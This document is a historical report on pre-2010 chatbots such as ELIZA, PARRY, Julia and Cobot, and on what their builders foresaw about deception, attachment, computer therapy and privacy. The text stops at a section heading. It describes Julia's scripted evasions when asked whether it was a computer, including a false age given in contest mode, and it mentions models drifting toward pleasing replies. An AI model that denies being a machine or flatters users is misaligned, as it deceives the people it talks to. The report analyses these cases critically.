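# What early chatbot and virtual-character builders foresaw and missed about the harms of conversational AI

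## Who built talking programs before 2010, and how to judge their foresight

A chatbot is a computer program that holds a conversation in ordinary language. The first ones date from the 1960s, and by the 1990s, when programmers were putting them on the internet, they were usually called "chatterbots". Almost every chatbot before 2010 was scripted. People wrote its replies in advance, and the program picked one by matching patterns in the user's words. Today's large language models compose new replies instead and are far more capable. But several questions now raised about them, such as whether a machine should be allowed to pass for a person or befriend a user on a company's behalf, came up earlier among the builders and observers of the scripted programs.

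It is harder than it seems to judge how much of the later trouble these builders foresaw, partly because they worked in six different communities. These overlapped a little, but they met in different places and had different ideas of what made a program good.

### The communities

University AI laboratories built the first talking programs. Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, described a program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that conversed by typewriter in the manner of a psychotherapist. The stated purpose of the article, published in the leading computing journal *Communications of the ACM*, was to take the mystery out of the program. In the next decade Kenneth Colby built PARRY, which played a patient with paranoia. Shieber (1994), in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test*, recounts that psychiatrists who read transcripts of conversations with PARRY and with real patients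 did no better than chance at telling them apart. That experiment measured success by whether the program fooled experts. Weizenbaum set a stricter standard. He held that keeping a conversation going proved little, and that a program would show understanding only by drawing valid conclusions from what a person told it.

Around 1990, programmers began writing bots for MUDs, text-only virtual worlds where many players move about and talk by typing. The best known was Julia, by Michael Mauldin of Carnegie Mellon University. Mauldin also gave away the code of a simpler related bot, Colin, which others adapted. *What's An Agent, Anyway?* (Foner, 1993) records players asking Julia for directions, gossip and messages. A bot succeeded if players found it useful and tolerated its presence. Julia mostly kept quiet unless someone addressed it, and Foner observed that most bots without such manners were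 soon discarded.

From 1991, independent programmers could show their work at the Loebner Prize, a yearly contest based on Alan Turing's test of machine intelligence. At the first contest, judges exchanged typed messages with hidden people and programs and ranked them all from least to most human. The program with the best average rank won. Success meant seeming human to a stranger for a few minutes. Wallace's *History of Alice* describes how hundreds of volunteers who shared code online helped develop A.L.I.C.E., which won in 2000 and 2001. Leading academics disliked the event. Salon (2003) reported that Marvin Minsky, a founder of AI, sponsored a mock "Revocation Prize" against it.

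At Carnegie Mellon, Joseph Bates led the Oz Project, whose members wanted to build computer characters with the appeal of characters in films. They called these characters believable agents. Mateas (1999), in *An Oz-Centric Review of Interactive Drama and Believable Agents*, explains that the term comes from the character arts and does not mean that an agent is honest or trustworthy. Bugs Bunny is believable in this sense. The group took its requirements from books by animators and dramatists, but AI conferences were also open to the subject, and one gave believable agents their own track in 1994. An agent succeeded if its audience found it believable. Mateas contrasts this with the usual practice in AI of counting how many problems a program solves.

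Justine Cassell's group at the MIT Media Lab built embodied conversational agents, which are talking characters with animated faces and bodies that use gaze and gesture as people do. Cassell (2001), in *Embodied Conversational Agents*, contrasted this idea with a rival vision in which computers would vanish into everyday objects. The MIT Media Lab lists the group's papers at conferences on computer graphics, linguistics, user interfaces and autonomous agents. The group judged agents both by how users responded to them and by whether they helped users finish tasks. *More Than Just a Pretty Face*, by Cassell, Bickmore and colleagues, noted that users liked earlier embodied agents and found them engaging, but that evidence of the agents helping anyone finish a task was mixed. Timothy Bickmore later built relational agents, which are meant to form and keep a long-term social bond with a user.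 One measure of their success was a psychotherapy questionnaire about the working alliance, the bond and agreement between a helper and a client.

Companies were the last group to start building chatbots. Timothy Kay, Robert Hoffer and Peter Levitan started ActiveBuddy in January 2000. The next year, the company put a chatbot named SmarterChild on AOL Instant Messenger, where it appeared in a user's list of friends. Hsu (2025), in *SmarterChild*, says the bot's writers included schoolteachers and a rock musician. Companies like ActiveBuddy answered to investors and customers, so they judged a bot by how many people used it and whether anyone would pay for it.

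People did move between these circles. Weizenbaum sat on the committee of the first Loebner contest, and Colby entered it. According to Stern's *Unconscious Thinking* (2004), Mauldin also entered Julia in the contest and later started a company with Peter Plantec, who wrote a book on virtual humans. The circles also all measured a program mainly by the impression it made on a judge, a player, an audience or a customer, though a program could make an excellent impression and still leave its user misled or worse off.

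### How a scripted chatbot works

A rule in A.L.I.C.E. pairs a pattern with a stored reply. In one of Wallace's examples, the pattern is "MY MOTHER *", where the asterisk matches any sequence of words. The stored reply is "Who else in your family", followed by the words the asterisk matched.

When a user types "My mother takes care of me", the program compares the sentence with its patterns word by word and matches it to this rule, with "takes care of me" filling the wildcard. It then swaps the pronouns, so that "me" becomes "you", and inserts the result into the stored reply to produce "Who else in your family takes care of you?"

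When no other pattern fits, the program falls back on a rule whose pattern is a lone asterisk, which matches anything. It then picks a random reply from a list of lines meant to steer the conversation back to subjects the script covers. Wallace's sample list includes "What's your favorite movie?", "How old are you?" and "What are you wearing?" Wallace worked out from the answers to leading questions, such as ones about age, that about half the people who talked to A.L.I.C.E. were under 18.

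The reply about the family looks attentive, but nothing in the rule depends on what the sentence means. If a user typed "My mother died in March", the same rule would produce "Who else in your family died in March?" unless someone had written a more specific pattern for that case.

ELIZA worked on the same principle with some refinements. Weizenbaum ranked the keywords, so that "I know everybody laughed at me" would draw a reply about "everybody" ("Who in particular are you thinking of?") and not about "I". The program also stored some phrases containing "my" and used one when a later message held no keyword. In the published sample conversation, the user types only "Bullies" and ELIZA uses a stored phrase to ask about the boyfriend mentioned at the start, which looks like insight. ELIZA discarded everything else the user typed, and when it had no keyword or stored phrase to use, it could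 print "Please go on".

The largest ELIZA dictionary in 1966 held about 50 keywords. By the early 2000s, A.L.I.C.E. had some 41,000 rules. Most of the gain came from labour and from the web, which let Wallace see what thousands of people typed. Their messages were repetitive, with about 2,000 words accounting for 95 percent of the first words.

Such a program could not learn from a user's approval. Instead, a person, whom Wallace calls the botmaster, read the logs and wrote better rules. Wallace once compared about 40 opening lines by the length of the conversations that followed. "What is your favorite movie?" led to the longest conversations, and a question about the causes of the First World War led to the shortest. But a person still had to run the comparison and act on it. Developers of today's language models train them partly on people's ratings of their answers, so a model can develop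 a tendency to give pleasing replies without anyone writing a rule for it.

A scripted program could only recombine text that its authors and its user had supplied. One exception was MegaHAL, a contest entry. Hutchens's *How MegaHAL Works* explains that the program used its conversations with users to build a statistical model of which words follow which. It learned vocabulary and word order this way, and even picked up a user's habit of typing two spaces after a full stop.

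Scripted bots could also do little to act in the world. Julia could walk around a virtual world and hand out play money, SmarterChild could look up a stock price, and the language Wallace's volunteers used to write their rules had a command for running other programs on the host computer. But a person had decided beforehand what each bot could do and when, and no scripted bot could make a plan of its own.

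Builders argued about how much these limits mattered. Wallace maintained that most casual talk is "stateless", meaning each reply depends only on the message before it. A commenter on Stern's post disagreed, arguing that if a bot remarks that the winter was mild and the user says "No it wasn't", the bot has no record of what the user is denying. Stern, who had developed virtual characters commercially, found it hard to care about a program that had no wants and never changed. All of them could observe first-hand how people behave towards a machine that understands very little.

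### The Turing test and the ELIZA effect

Turing proposed the test in 1950 to avoid the question of what intelligence is. A judge converses by text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. If the judge cannot, Turing reasoned, the machine is for all practical purposes intelligent. Shieber points out that Turing thought passing was enough to show intelligence but not required for it, so a machine could fail and still be intelligent. Turing also forecast that by 2000 the average judge would correctly identify the machine no more than 70 percent of the time after five minutes of conversation. Pretence was part of the design. In the version that opens Turing's paper, the judge has to tell a man from a woman while the man lies, and the computer then takes the man's place. The philosopher Ned Block objected that the test measures only an ability to fool people. PARRY needed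 little ability to do that because it played a paranoid patient. People expect such a patient to be evasive and to change the subject, so the program's failures looked like symptoms. Shieber calls this "PARRY's finesse", and it works for any persona (the name, age and life story that an author gives a program) that provides a good excuse for talking nonsense.

The ELIZA effect is the tendency to credit a program with understanding because its replies look like a person's. It is named after Weizenbaum's program, which some users could hardly believe was not human. Dillon (2019), in *The Ineradicable Eliza Effect and Its Dangers*, quotes cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter's 1995 definition, which says that people "read far more understanding than is warranted" into words that a computer has strung together. Hofstadter's trivial example is someone who thinks a cash machine is grateful because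 its screen prints "THANK YOU". Weizenbaum had explained the effect in 1966 and had chosen the psychotherapist's role to exploit it. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist answers "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the question has a purpose rather than concluding that the psychiatrist has never heard of boats. ELIZA's users likewise assumed knowledge that the program lacked and, up to a point, defended that impression against odd replies. ELIZA relied on hiding its lack of understanding, but Weizenbaum thought a useful successor would have to show its user where it had misunderstood.

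### What counts as foresight

Builders and critics made so many remarks about these programs that some were bound to come true, so a remark counts as foresight here only if it meets three conditions. First, a builder or close observer must have made it before 2010. Remarks made at events before then qualify even if the proceedings were published later. Second, it must include a mechanism, a chain of steps leading from some feature of the program to a harm. Third, someone must have later recorded a matching harm.

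The main test of foresight is whether a warning explains how the harm would happen. "A certain danger lurks there", Weizenbaum wrote in 1966, which by itself expresses only unease. But in the sentence before it, he explains that it is easy to create an illusion of understanding, and that people may then credit the program with judgment that deserves belief.

Brown and Duguid gave a fuller warning in *The Social Life of Information* about software agents that claim to represent a user's interests while secretly serving someone else's. They explained that a company has a reason to tilt a recommendation and that the user cannot inspect the mathematics behind it. Publishers had already paid Amazon for some of its book endorsements, and American Airlines' reservation system had favoured the airline's own flights. A warning based on such precedents still counts as foresight, and most useful foresight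 probably works this way.

A later harm confirms a warning only if the warning was about that kind of harm. Hofstadter explained the mechanism of the ELIZA effect well, but the harm he had in mind was hype about AI research, and Dillon notes that he left out the social and ethical consequences. A lonely person's attachment to a chatbot would not confirm his warning, even if the psychology is similar.

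This report sorts warnings into three grades, because whether a harm has arrived is often a matter of degree. A warning is borne out if the harm happened and the evidence points to the predicted mechanism. It is undecided if the evidence is thin or disputed, or if the harm is real but may have another cause. It is not borne out if the harm did not appear even though the predicted circumstances came about or the predicted date passed.

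Anyone who already knows how things turned out and searches forty years of papers for predictions that fit will find some. These hits reveal little about the forecasters unless someone also counts the misses, which are easy to find. Brown and Duguid quote a study that expected at least a quarter of computer users to let personal agents anticipate their needs by 2005. That looks like a miss, though a reader determined to defend it could point to Amazon's recommendations. They also report Bill Gates's confident prediction that bots would soon develop personality. It had no date and no definition of personality, so nothing could have proved it wrong, and it earns no credit now that chatbots have personalities of a sort.

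## ELIZA and the dispute over computer therapy, 1966 to 1976

Joseph Weizenbaum and Kenneth Colby worked together before they quarrelled over computer therapy. In 1963 Weizenbaum published SLIP, a set of programming tools meant partly for behavioural scientists, and thanked Colby, a Stanford psychiatrist, for his advice. Weizenbaum later moved to MIT, used SLIP to write ELIZA, and published the program in January 1966. A month later Colby and two colleagues proposed treating psychiatric patients with a conversational program. By 1976 Weizenbaum was arguing that nobody should use a computer as a therapist, even if it could do the job.

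### The program and its therapist script

ELIZA was a general program for running scripts, and the therapist was one of its scripts. An author could change a script's keywords and rules without changing the program, and by 1966 scripts existed in English, Welsh and German. Weizenbaum named the program after Eliza Doolittle, the flower seller in *Pygmalion* whose teacher trains her to speak like a lady, because a "teacher" could also keep improving the program's speech.

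Weizenbaum explained ELIZA's pattern matching by comparing the program to a foreigner who hears "I am very unhappy these days," understands only "I am," and, wanting to seem sympathetic, replies, "How long have you been very unhappy these days?"

The therapist's role was practical for Weizenbaum (1966) because a therapist can pretend to know nothing about the world, so the program did not need stored facts about it. Many lines in the script he printed also assume that the user is a patient receiving treatment. If a user typed "I am happy", the stored replies included "How have I helped you to be happy" and "Has your treatment made you happy". The words "computer" and "machine" had a rank of 50, and no other keyword ranked above 15. So a user who remarked that this was only a machine would get back "Do computers worry you" or a similar question, which returned the conversation to the user's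 problems.

### What users did, and the legend

The 1966 paper contains very little about users' reactions. Weizenbaum wrote that some subjects were "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many or describe them. The famous story about his secretary comes from his 1967 follow-up paper, *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. She had watched him work on the program for a long time and asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she asked him to leave the room.

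The secretary knew she was typing to a machine, though many retellings leave this out. In Weizenbaum's own 1976 account, the complaints about logs are a separate episode, in which people accused him of spying after he suggested recording everyone's conversations. One popular version combines the two, so that the secretary is outraged to learn that Weizenbaum can read the logs, and presents the story as proof that a simple program can deceive a naive user. Her knowledge matters for the later debate about disclosure (telling users that they are talking to a machine). Disclosure would have corrected the subjects who took ELIZA for a person, but it would have told the secretary nothing new.

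In *The Promise of the Doctor Program*, McCorduck (2020) gives a similar eyewitness account of the Soviet computer scientist Andrei Yershov trying Colby's program at Stanford in 1965. Yershov typed that he was tired from travelling and being away from home. The program answered, "Tell me about your family", and he began to confide his worries about his wife and children while McCorduck and others looked on. Few people were better placed to understand what the program was. These anecdotes cannot show how common such reactions were.

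*ELIZA Reinterpreted* (Shrager, 2024) argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA as a platform for studying how people interpret, and misinterpret, what a computer prints. That corrects the usual account, repeated by the digital mental health network eMHIC, in which he made ELIZA as satire and was alarmed when people liked it. Weizenbaum had been thinking about how people interpret and misinterpret computers since at least 1962, when he wrote in an article about a board-game program that the author of an "artificially intelligent" program sets out "to fool some observers for some time". He suggested measuring the author's success by multiplying the percentage of observers fooled by the time they took to catch on.

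In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum listed experiments to find out how a script could keep people believing for a long time that a human was typing, and how far he could degrade the program before they stopped believing it. He also wanted to know what people would come to believe about a machine if they knew from the start that it was one. An unpublished outline that Shrager's circle found in the MIT archives opens with a related problem, that a person can feel understood when the other party has grasped only a fragment. Weizenbaum never ran the experiments, but psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital used ELIZA to study two-party conversation. The sociologist Harold Garfinkel took up related questions but did not publish the work.

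Other people's versions of ELIZA then became better known than the original. Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the company that built the hardware for the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet, used the published paper to write his own version in Lisp. It spread over the network to AI laboratories. In 1977 a magazine printed a short version in BASIC, which hobbyists typed into their first home computers. People in the laboratories and hobbyists both knew ELIZA as a computer therapist and had no reason to think of it as a research tool. The original code went unseen for about fifty years. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe finding a nearly complete printout among Weizenbaum's papers and running the program again on an emulated IBM 7094, the type of computer it was written for.

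Shrager presents the research-platform account as a hypothesis, and some of the evidence for it is weak, such as the wording of the 1966 title. Weizenbaum later told McCorduck that ELIZA simulated, or caricatured, a therapist. But the 1962 article and the list of experiments are solid evidence that he worried about people misreading machines before the public took any interest in ELIZA, and that his warning was not just a reaction to what his secretary did.

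### Colby's case for computer therapists

In *A computer method of psychotherapy*, Colby, Watt and Gilbert (1966) presented their program as a response to the shortage of therapists. They wrote that it was not yet ready for patients, but that hospitals and clinics that lacked staff could use it if the method proved beneficial. Because many people could share one large computer, a system could handle "several hundred patients an hour". The therapist would help design and run the system and become "a much more efficient man", no longer limited to one patient at a time.

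Colby was comparing computer therapy with no treatment. McCorduck recalls that a patient in a state hospital might see a therapist once a month, with luck. In 1967 Colby answered the charge that a machine would dehumanize people by arguing that herding thousands of patients into such hospitals was already dehumanizing, and that computers might offer a way to treat them as individuals again.

The two men also fought over credit. According to McCorduck, Weizenbaum said that Colby's program was just a version of ELIZA, while Colby said that he had added real psychiatric skill and was trying to make something useful from what Weizenbaum had left as a toy. McCorduck suggests that Weizenbaum may have turned to moral objections because his complaint about credit failed. She sided with Colby and describes Weizenbaum as her enemy, so her guess at his motives deserves some caution. Her memory of the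 technical history is also shaky. She calls SLIP a dialect of Lisp, but Weizenbaum had built it as an addition to Fortran and had criticised enthusiasts of all-purpose languages like Lisp.

### What the PARRY tests measured

Colby's next well-known program was PARRY, which simulated a paranoid patient. Its internal levels of fear, anger and mistrust changed with what the interviewer typed. Colby, Hilf and colleagues tested whether it behaved like a real patient in *A Resemblance Test for the Validation of a Computer Simulation* (1971). They had judges rate the degree of paranoia in teletyped interviews, some with paranoid patients and some with versions of the program. The researchers considered the resemblance satisfactory.

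For *Can Expert Judges, Using Transcripts of Teletyped Psychiatric Interviews* (1972), Colby and Hilf sent 100 randomly chosen psychiatrists two transcripts, one of an interview with a patient and one of an interview with the program PARRY, and asked which was which. Of the 41 who replied, 21 (51 percent) were right. Because psychiatrists might not know what a computer's mistakes look like, the researchers repeated the test with 100 computer scientists. Of the 67 who replied, 32 (48 percent) were right.

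Because there were only 41 replies, the psychiatrists' true success rate could be anywhere from about 36 to 67 percent. The judges read finished transcripts and could not ask their own questions. Colby's group recognised that a failure to tell the program from the patients gave them little idea of how to improve the model. The test also had little bearing on the 1966 proposal, because a program that sounds like a disturbed patient may still be unable to help one.

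### Weizenbaum's argument in 1976

Weizenbaum's wide-ranging and often angry book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) argued that computers ought not to do some tasks, whether or not they can. Buchanan (1976), in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, summarized its argument as two premises and a conclusion. The first premise, about human dignity, is that it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole persons. The second is that computers can never fully understand human problems, because some human experience cannot be put into language. The conclusion is that it is wrong to give computers tasks that require understanding of, and empathy for, human problems.

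The argument depends on both premises. If a computer could understand a patient fully, it might treat that patient as a whole person. If dignity did not matter, the computer's lack of understanding would be just one defect to weigh against the benefits.

Bruce Buchanan, a Stanford computer scientist, gives a fair summary, but Weizenbaum did not claim that machines would always be stupid. In *A Response to John McCarthy*, a reply to another critic, Weizenbaum (1976) quoted his book as saying that he saw no way to put a limit on how intelligent a computer could become. He argued that a computer's intelligence must remain alien to some human concerns because it acquires its knowledge through a different kind of life from ours. In 1966 he had treated ELIZA's failure to understand as an engineering problem. He had hoped that a later version would detect the contradiction if a user claimed to be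 unmarried and afterwards mentioned a wife, and would infer that the user might be widowed or divorced. By 1976 he thought that no such improvement would be enough.

His objection to machine therapy relied more on dignity, and he explained it by comparison with surgery. Surgeons have to distance themselves from patients to cut them open, and after years of this many come to see everyone, including themselves, as objects. He feared that computer therapy would lead patients to see themselves that way too, and that this view of what it means to be human would do ruinous harm to the whole culture.

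### The replies

John McCarthy, who had coined the term "artificial intelligence" and led Stanford's AI laboratory, wrote the most hostile review, titled "An Unreasonable Book". He attributed much of Weizenbaum's position to "new left" politics and told outsiders that fights over jobs at MIT lay behind the book. Weizenbaum called these tactics indecent, and they don't answer his argument. McCarthy's more serious objection was that he could not see what would be wrong with a computer therapist that cured people. He compared Weizenbaum's qualms to old religious objections to dissecting the human body, which the Church eventually gave up without concluding that people were only machines.

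Weizenbaum answered that prefrontal lobotomy also "cures" certain disorders, and asked what harm it did to the patient. This is a good reply to anyone who judges a treatment only by its effect on symptoms, but it does not show that computer therapy does comparable harm. Doctors could see what lobotomy did to people, while the damage Weizenbaum expected from computer therapy was still a prediction.

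Buchanan was more sympathetic but found the dignity premise hard to apply, since an election treats voters as anonymous units and most people want it to. Weizenbaum also wanted scientists to renounce projects with irreversible and partly unforeseeable side effects, a rule that Buchanan thought would stop almost any interesting research. Buchanan was most troubled by passages in which Weizenbaum questioned whether scientists should have to give reasons for stopping such work. He preferred programs that could explain their reasoning, run by people who understood the programs' limits and were willing to overrule them.

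Lederberg (1976), a Stanford geneticist who had worked on AI programs for chemistry, accepted part of the premise about machines, agreeing that compassion and judgment depend on a lifetime of being human, or of "having shared love". But he rejected the larger claim that science could never explain the human mind. He pointed out that biologists had once said much the same about reproduction, before the structure of DNA turned out to be simple. He also disagreed that a mechanical view of people leads to cruelty, because belief in a special life force had been part of the worst tyrannies he knew of, including Nazism.

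In September 1976, Weizenbaum told Buchanan that Lederberg seemed to have revised his review partly in response to comments, but that McCarthy was not inclined to change his own (Weizenbaum, 1976).

### If the machine helps

Lederberg thought people should treat a complex program as an experiment, "to be validated only by experience". Later researchers tested computer therapy in this way. Psychiatric Times describes a trial in which a computer program and a human therapist were both very effective. Patients on a waiting list had not improved after six weeks or at a follow-up two months later. Another program, for obsessive-compulsive disorder, helped patients at least as much as medication did but substantially less than the best behaviour therapists.

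Those programs followed a set course of treatment, but the chatbot Therabot composes its own replies. *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (Heinz and colleagues, 2025) tested it with 210 adults who had symptoms of depression or anxiety, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. They were randomly assigned to use Therabot for four weeks or be put on a waiting list. Among those with depression, scores on a standard questionnaire fell by about 6.1 points with Therabot and 2.6 points on the waiting list. Users rated their working alliance with the chatbot about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with human therapists.

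The trial is good evidence for Colby's claim that a machine can be better than nothing. It does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, because no group in the trial saw one. It also casts some doubt on Colby's hope of treating hundreds of patients an hour, because the service still depended on trained people to monitor the conversations and step in when a user seemed at risk or the chatbot gave a bad answer. The results do not carry over to general-purpose chatbots not designed or supervised as therapy, some of which have since been linked to suicides and delusions.

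The trial also shows that a program can relieve symptoms without having lived a human life, which counts against the view that a machine must fail as a therapist because it cannot share human experience. It does not refute Weizenbaum's dignity premise, because he never said that the patient would feel no better. But that premise is weakest in the situation Colby described, where the alternative is a crowded ward and no one to talk to, and stronger where a hospital could pay for therapists and buys software instead. Researchers could test Weizenbaum's claim that patients would come to see themselves as objects, but not with a depression questionnaire. They would have to ask people how they think of themselves after months of confiding in a machine, which is close to the research that Weizenbaum had planned for ELIZA in 1966.

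## Julia and Cobot in text-based online worlds, 1990 to 2001

Joseph Weizenbaum wanted to find out how long a program could keep people believing that a human was typing, but he never ran the experiment. Michael Mauldin came closer in 1990, when he built the bot Julia for the text-only virtual worlds called MUDs. According to a column in Time, he wanted to see whether software could trick people into thinking they were talking to another person. A decade later, researchers at AT&T put another bot, Cobot, into a MUD and let users train it with rewards and punishments.

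### What Julia did

A player who connects to a MUD reads a description of a room and types commands to walk through an exit, pick up an object or talk. Everyone in the room can read what the player says, while a whisper reaches one person and a "page" reaches someone in another room. The world stays in place when players log off, and many MUDs let players add rooms, so newcomers easily get lost.

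Julia was most useful as a guide. It ran on a workstation in Pittsburgh, connected to a MUD as a human player would, and spent most of its time walking around to map it. When Foner asked for figures, Julia replied that it had been to 1,605 rooms, had seen 2,688 different names and was carrying 144 messages for 98 players. Foner relied on it heavily as a newcomer, and Foner's 1993 chapter *A sociological look at muds, Julia, and those who interact with her* describes once staying away from that MUD because Julia was offline. Julia also stored players' remarks and repeated them to anyone who asked for gossip. On request, it printed a song telling players to be careful because "Julia's always watching you".

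Mauldin gave Julia the persona of a blonde woman who lived in Pittsburgh, and he prepared for players who doubted it. Foner printed some code that Julia shared with the simpler bot Colin. The code contains 24 patterns for catching questions or accusations about being a machine, such as "are you a computer" or "you are a program". Any match triggered an evasive reply, picked more or less at random. When a student asked if Julia was human, it answered, "Is the Pope Polish?", which implied yes because the Pope at the time was Polish. But Julia did not keep up the pretence consistently, and would give an answer in bytes if a player asked how much memory it used.

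Mauldin knew that a helpful answer could give the bot away. At the 1991 Loebner Prize contest, a judge asked Julia's age, and it truthfully replied that it was 1 year and 10 months old. Mauldin then added a "contest mode" that turned off some revealing answers. In a test the next year, Julia first said it was 2 years and 6 months old. After Mauldin switched on contest mode, it gave its age as 21 years and 6 months.

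### Barry

In July 1992 a player spent 13 days trying to seduce Julia. Mauldin circulated about half of the log, changing the player's name to Barry and leaving out the more indecent proposals. Men made so many advances to Julia that much of its code dealt with detecting and deflecting them.

Barry soon noticed that Julia answered too fast, which was the best clue that it was a program. He asked about this on 14 July and again, in capitals, on the 19th, when Julia replied that its map did not seem to work. On the 20th he asked if it was "synthetic", and it said it could not understand him. He asked if it was real, and it said it was as real as he was. The next day Julia produced a stock line asking whether it had convinced him yet that it was a computer, and Barry decided, "I guess your real". Later that day he changed his mind and told Julia it was a fake, and it answered, "That's what I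 can't tell you."

On 22 July Barry finally asked other players about Julia, and one told him "It's all macros", meaning canned responses. Foner could not decide whether Julia had passed a Turing test or Barry had failed one. Mauldin later told Time that Barry had mistaken Julia's brush-offs for coyness, and the columnist considered the episode a success for the program.

The log shows that Barry kept getting suspicious over the 13 days, but Julia's evasions kept him from being sure. He asked directly, three times in two days, whether Julia was real, and an honest answer to the first question would probably have ended the courtship. The coyness explanation is plausible, because a reluctant woman and a program that understood nothing might both give short, irrelevant replies. The log's only record of how Barry felt when he found out is his remark that he was "an ant among lizards".

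### Lara

Lara, a student who planned to teach primary school, had met Julia only a few days before Foner interviewed her. She mistook Julia for a person and found it dull. When Julia could not interpret what someone typed, it tended to talk about hockey, its assigned topic for that year's contest. Lara wondered why such a keen fan did not know what the Stanley Cup was. She tried to be patient with what she took for poor social skills, considered whether Julia might have Down's syndrome, and then began to avoid it.

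After the interview she talked to Julia again and realised within ten minutes that it was a bot, because it kept repeating its questions. Foner had not told her, though a researcher's interest in Julia was a hint. She also had some relevant experience, having once written sample dialogue for a friend's similar program.

Lara told Foner that the discovery made her feel frightened, giddy, excited and sympathetic, and that she then quizzed Julia to prove she knew more than a machine. Foner asked how she would feel about a bot so good that she could never tell it was one. She found the idea exciting but "hollow", and said she would want to know whether the person she was talking to was real. She said she would be polite to a bot but would not try to befriend it, because it could not become attached to her and the effort would be wasted.

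Lara's experience is a good argument for disclosure, because she wanted to decide whom to care about and could not do that without knowing who was a person. Foner was more interested in how Julia had lost a user. Julia could have guided Lara around the whole MUD, but it seemed human enough that Lara never thought to ask it for directions.

### Warnings from other players

The players' own remedy was to tell each other that Julia was a bot. Robyn Kozierok, a graduate student in Foner's research group, already knew this when she first tried Julia, but about half the players she met in her two or three hours with it went out of their way to warn her. Foner first attributed this to men being overly attentive to female characters, but Kozierok said that female characters warned her too. Some may have wanted to save her from wasting her feelings on a machine. Foner thought a warning was so likely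 that he took Lara to a quiet street for the interview, in case a passer-by gave Julia away.

Experienced players could also recognize a bot without talking to it. After a crash, bots usually reconnected first because they kept trying every few seconds, so players said that the name online longest was in the "'bot spot". Foner once found a human friend there because the friend's software had reconnected him ten seconds before a real bot.

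Informal warnings were free and did not depend on the honesty of the bot's owner, but they required other people who knew the truth and were willing to share it. Barry spent nearly two weeks asking Julia before he asked a room full of players and got his answer immediately. Someone talking to a chatbot in a private window has no one else there to ask.

### Useful or misleading

Foner concluded that designers "walk a fine line" between making an agent useful and misleading people. Julia's human manner helped even people who knew it was a bot, because they could ask for things in ordinary language. For example, when Foner noticed a mistake in the count of gifts kept by Xeglon, a related bot, Foner asked Xeglon who had written it and told it to pass on a bug report. Xeglon delivered the author's explanation the next day, and Foner did not need to read a manual or look up an address.

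But this benefit came from plain language, and a bot can use plain language without denying that it is a bot. Julia's false age and evasive answers about being a robot didn't help anyone find a room. Foner was right that a natural manner can mislead people by itself, as it misled Lara, who never asked whether Julia was a bot. Barry did ask, and in his case Mauldin could have removed most of the deception without making Julia a worse guide.

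Foner also thought the risk was small, because Julia deliberately misled people about only one important thing, whether it was human, and that risk vanished once a player learned the truth. That argument covers false beliefs but not feelings. Linda Julien, the experienced programmer who first told Foner about Julia, knew it was a program, yet said during a long maintenance break that she really missed it. Foner compared her reaction to what people feel about humans and pets. Nobody suggested that this harmed her, but her case, like that of Weizenbaum's secretary, shows that people can become emotionally involved with a program even when they know what it is.

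### Julia as a woman

Julia mentioned premenstrual syndrome or its period about two days a month. In *Rising up from the MUD*, an article on gender in software design, Zdenek (1999) observed that most researchers in the humanities and social sciences had come to question whether new communications technology was liberating, but that the press and software designers still tended to see it that way. Julia's talk of PMS is one reason to question that view, because it made a stereotype of women part of the program.

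In Barry's log, Julia replied that it had PMS when he asked yet again how it answered so fast. The reply had nothing to do with the question, but Barry accepted it and promised not to bother Julia during "this chemical imbalance". The stereotype of the irrational woman excused Julia's nonsense, much as paranoia had excused PARRY's. But the same line made sense when Kozierok asked Julia how it felt and then why it felt terrible, and Foner used that exchange to show that Julia could follow a conversation.

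Mauldin may have made Julia female to encourage men to interact with it. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2006) cites Foner for this claim. If so, the persona invited the advances that much of Julia's code had to deflect. Users can also bring their own stereotypes. *Ideal technologies, ideal women*, a study of users of the companion chatbot Replika, found that they thought they were customising their bots but ended up projecting old fantasies about male control of women onto the bots.

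### Cobot in the Living Room

Cobot lived in LambdaMOO, a MUD laid out as a mansion, where many residents had known each other for years. From September 1999 it spent most of its time in the Living Room, a busy public space. *Cobot in LambdaMOO* (Isbell, Kearns and colleagues, 2000) reports that Cobot counted who did what to whom, including speech, hugs and kicks. In three months it recorded more than 550,000 events, or about one every eleven seconds.

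Residents could ask Cobot "who loves me" to find out whom they interacted with most, or ask how they stood with a particular person. Cobot once told Charles Isbell, the lead author, that a friend was 14th on his list of playmates and that he was first on the friend's. About 3 in every 1,000 events in the room were directed at Cobot before it offered statistics, and more than 50 were afterwards. Residents competed to become its favourite playmate or the "most hugged" person.

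The team had not expected the competition, but they liked how people talked about their statistics and added features such as the relative rankings to encourage this talk. Some residents then made too much noise by repeatedly questioning Cobot aloud, so the team gave everyone a command to silence Cobot for a while and let selected regulars tell it to ignore a particular player.

The team also wanted Cobot to be provocative. Cobot made conversation by matching words in a user's message to sentences in a few long documents, which the team chose partly because they were controversial enough to keep people talking. The first was the manifesto against industrial society by Theodore Kaczynski, the terrorist known as the Unabomber. Interaction rose steeply, and one resident complained, apparently joking, that Isbell was turning Cobot into a communist. The team cited the amount of interaction as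 evidence that Cobot had become part of the community, but it was better evidence of engagement, since people may spend a lot of time with something that also annoys them.

The researchers took more care over logging. Isbell spent several months as a resident, making friends and asking people's views, before bringing Cobot into the Living Room. Some residents still raised questions about privacy, sometimes jokingly and sometimes seriously. Cobot recorded only what happened in its presence and, unlike Julia, did not repeat people's words. It generally answered questions only about the person asking, and it whispered the answers unless that person wanted the room to hear. The 2006 account also mentions a command for opting out of the statistics, which included everyone else by default.

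Some residents complained about the extra noise, and others said in 2000 that Cobot had "irreparably" changed the Living Room, a word the later account leaves out. It is hard to know how many residents felt this way, because Cobot's builders wrote the accounts and did not count the objectors.

### Learning from reward and punishment

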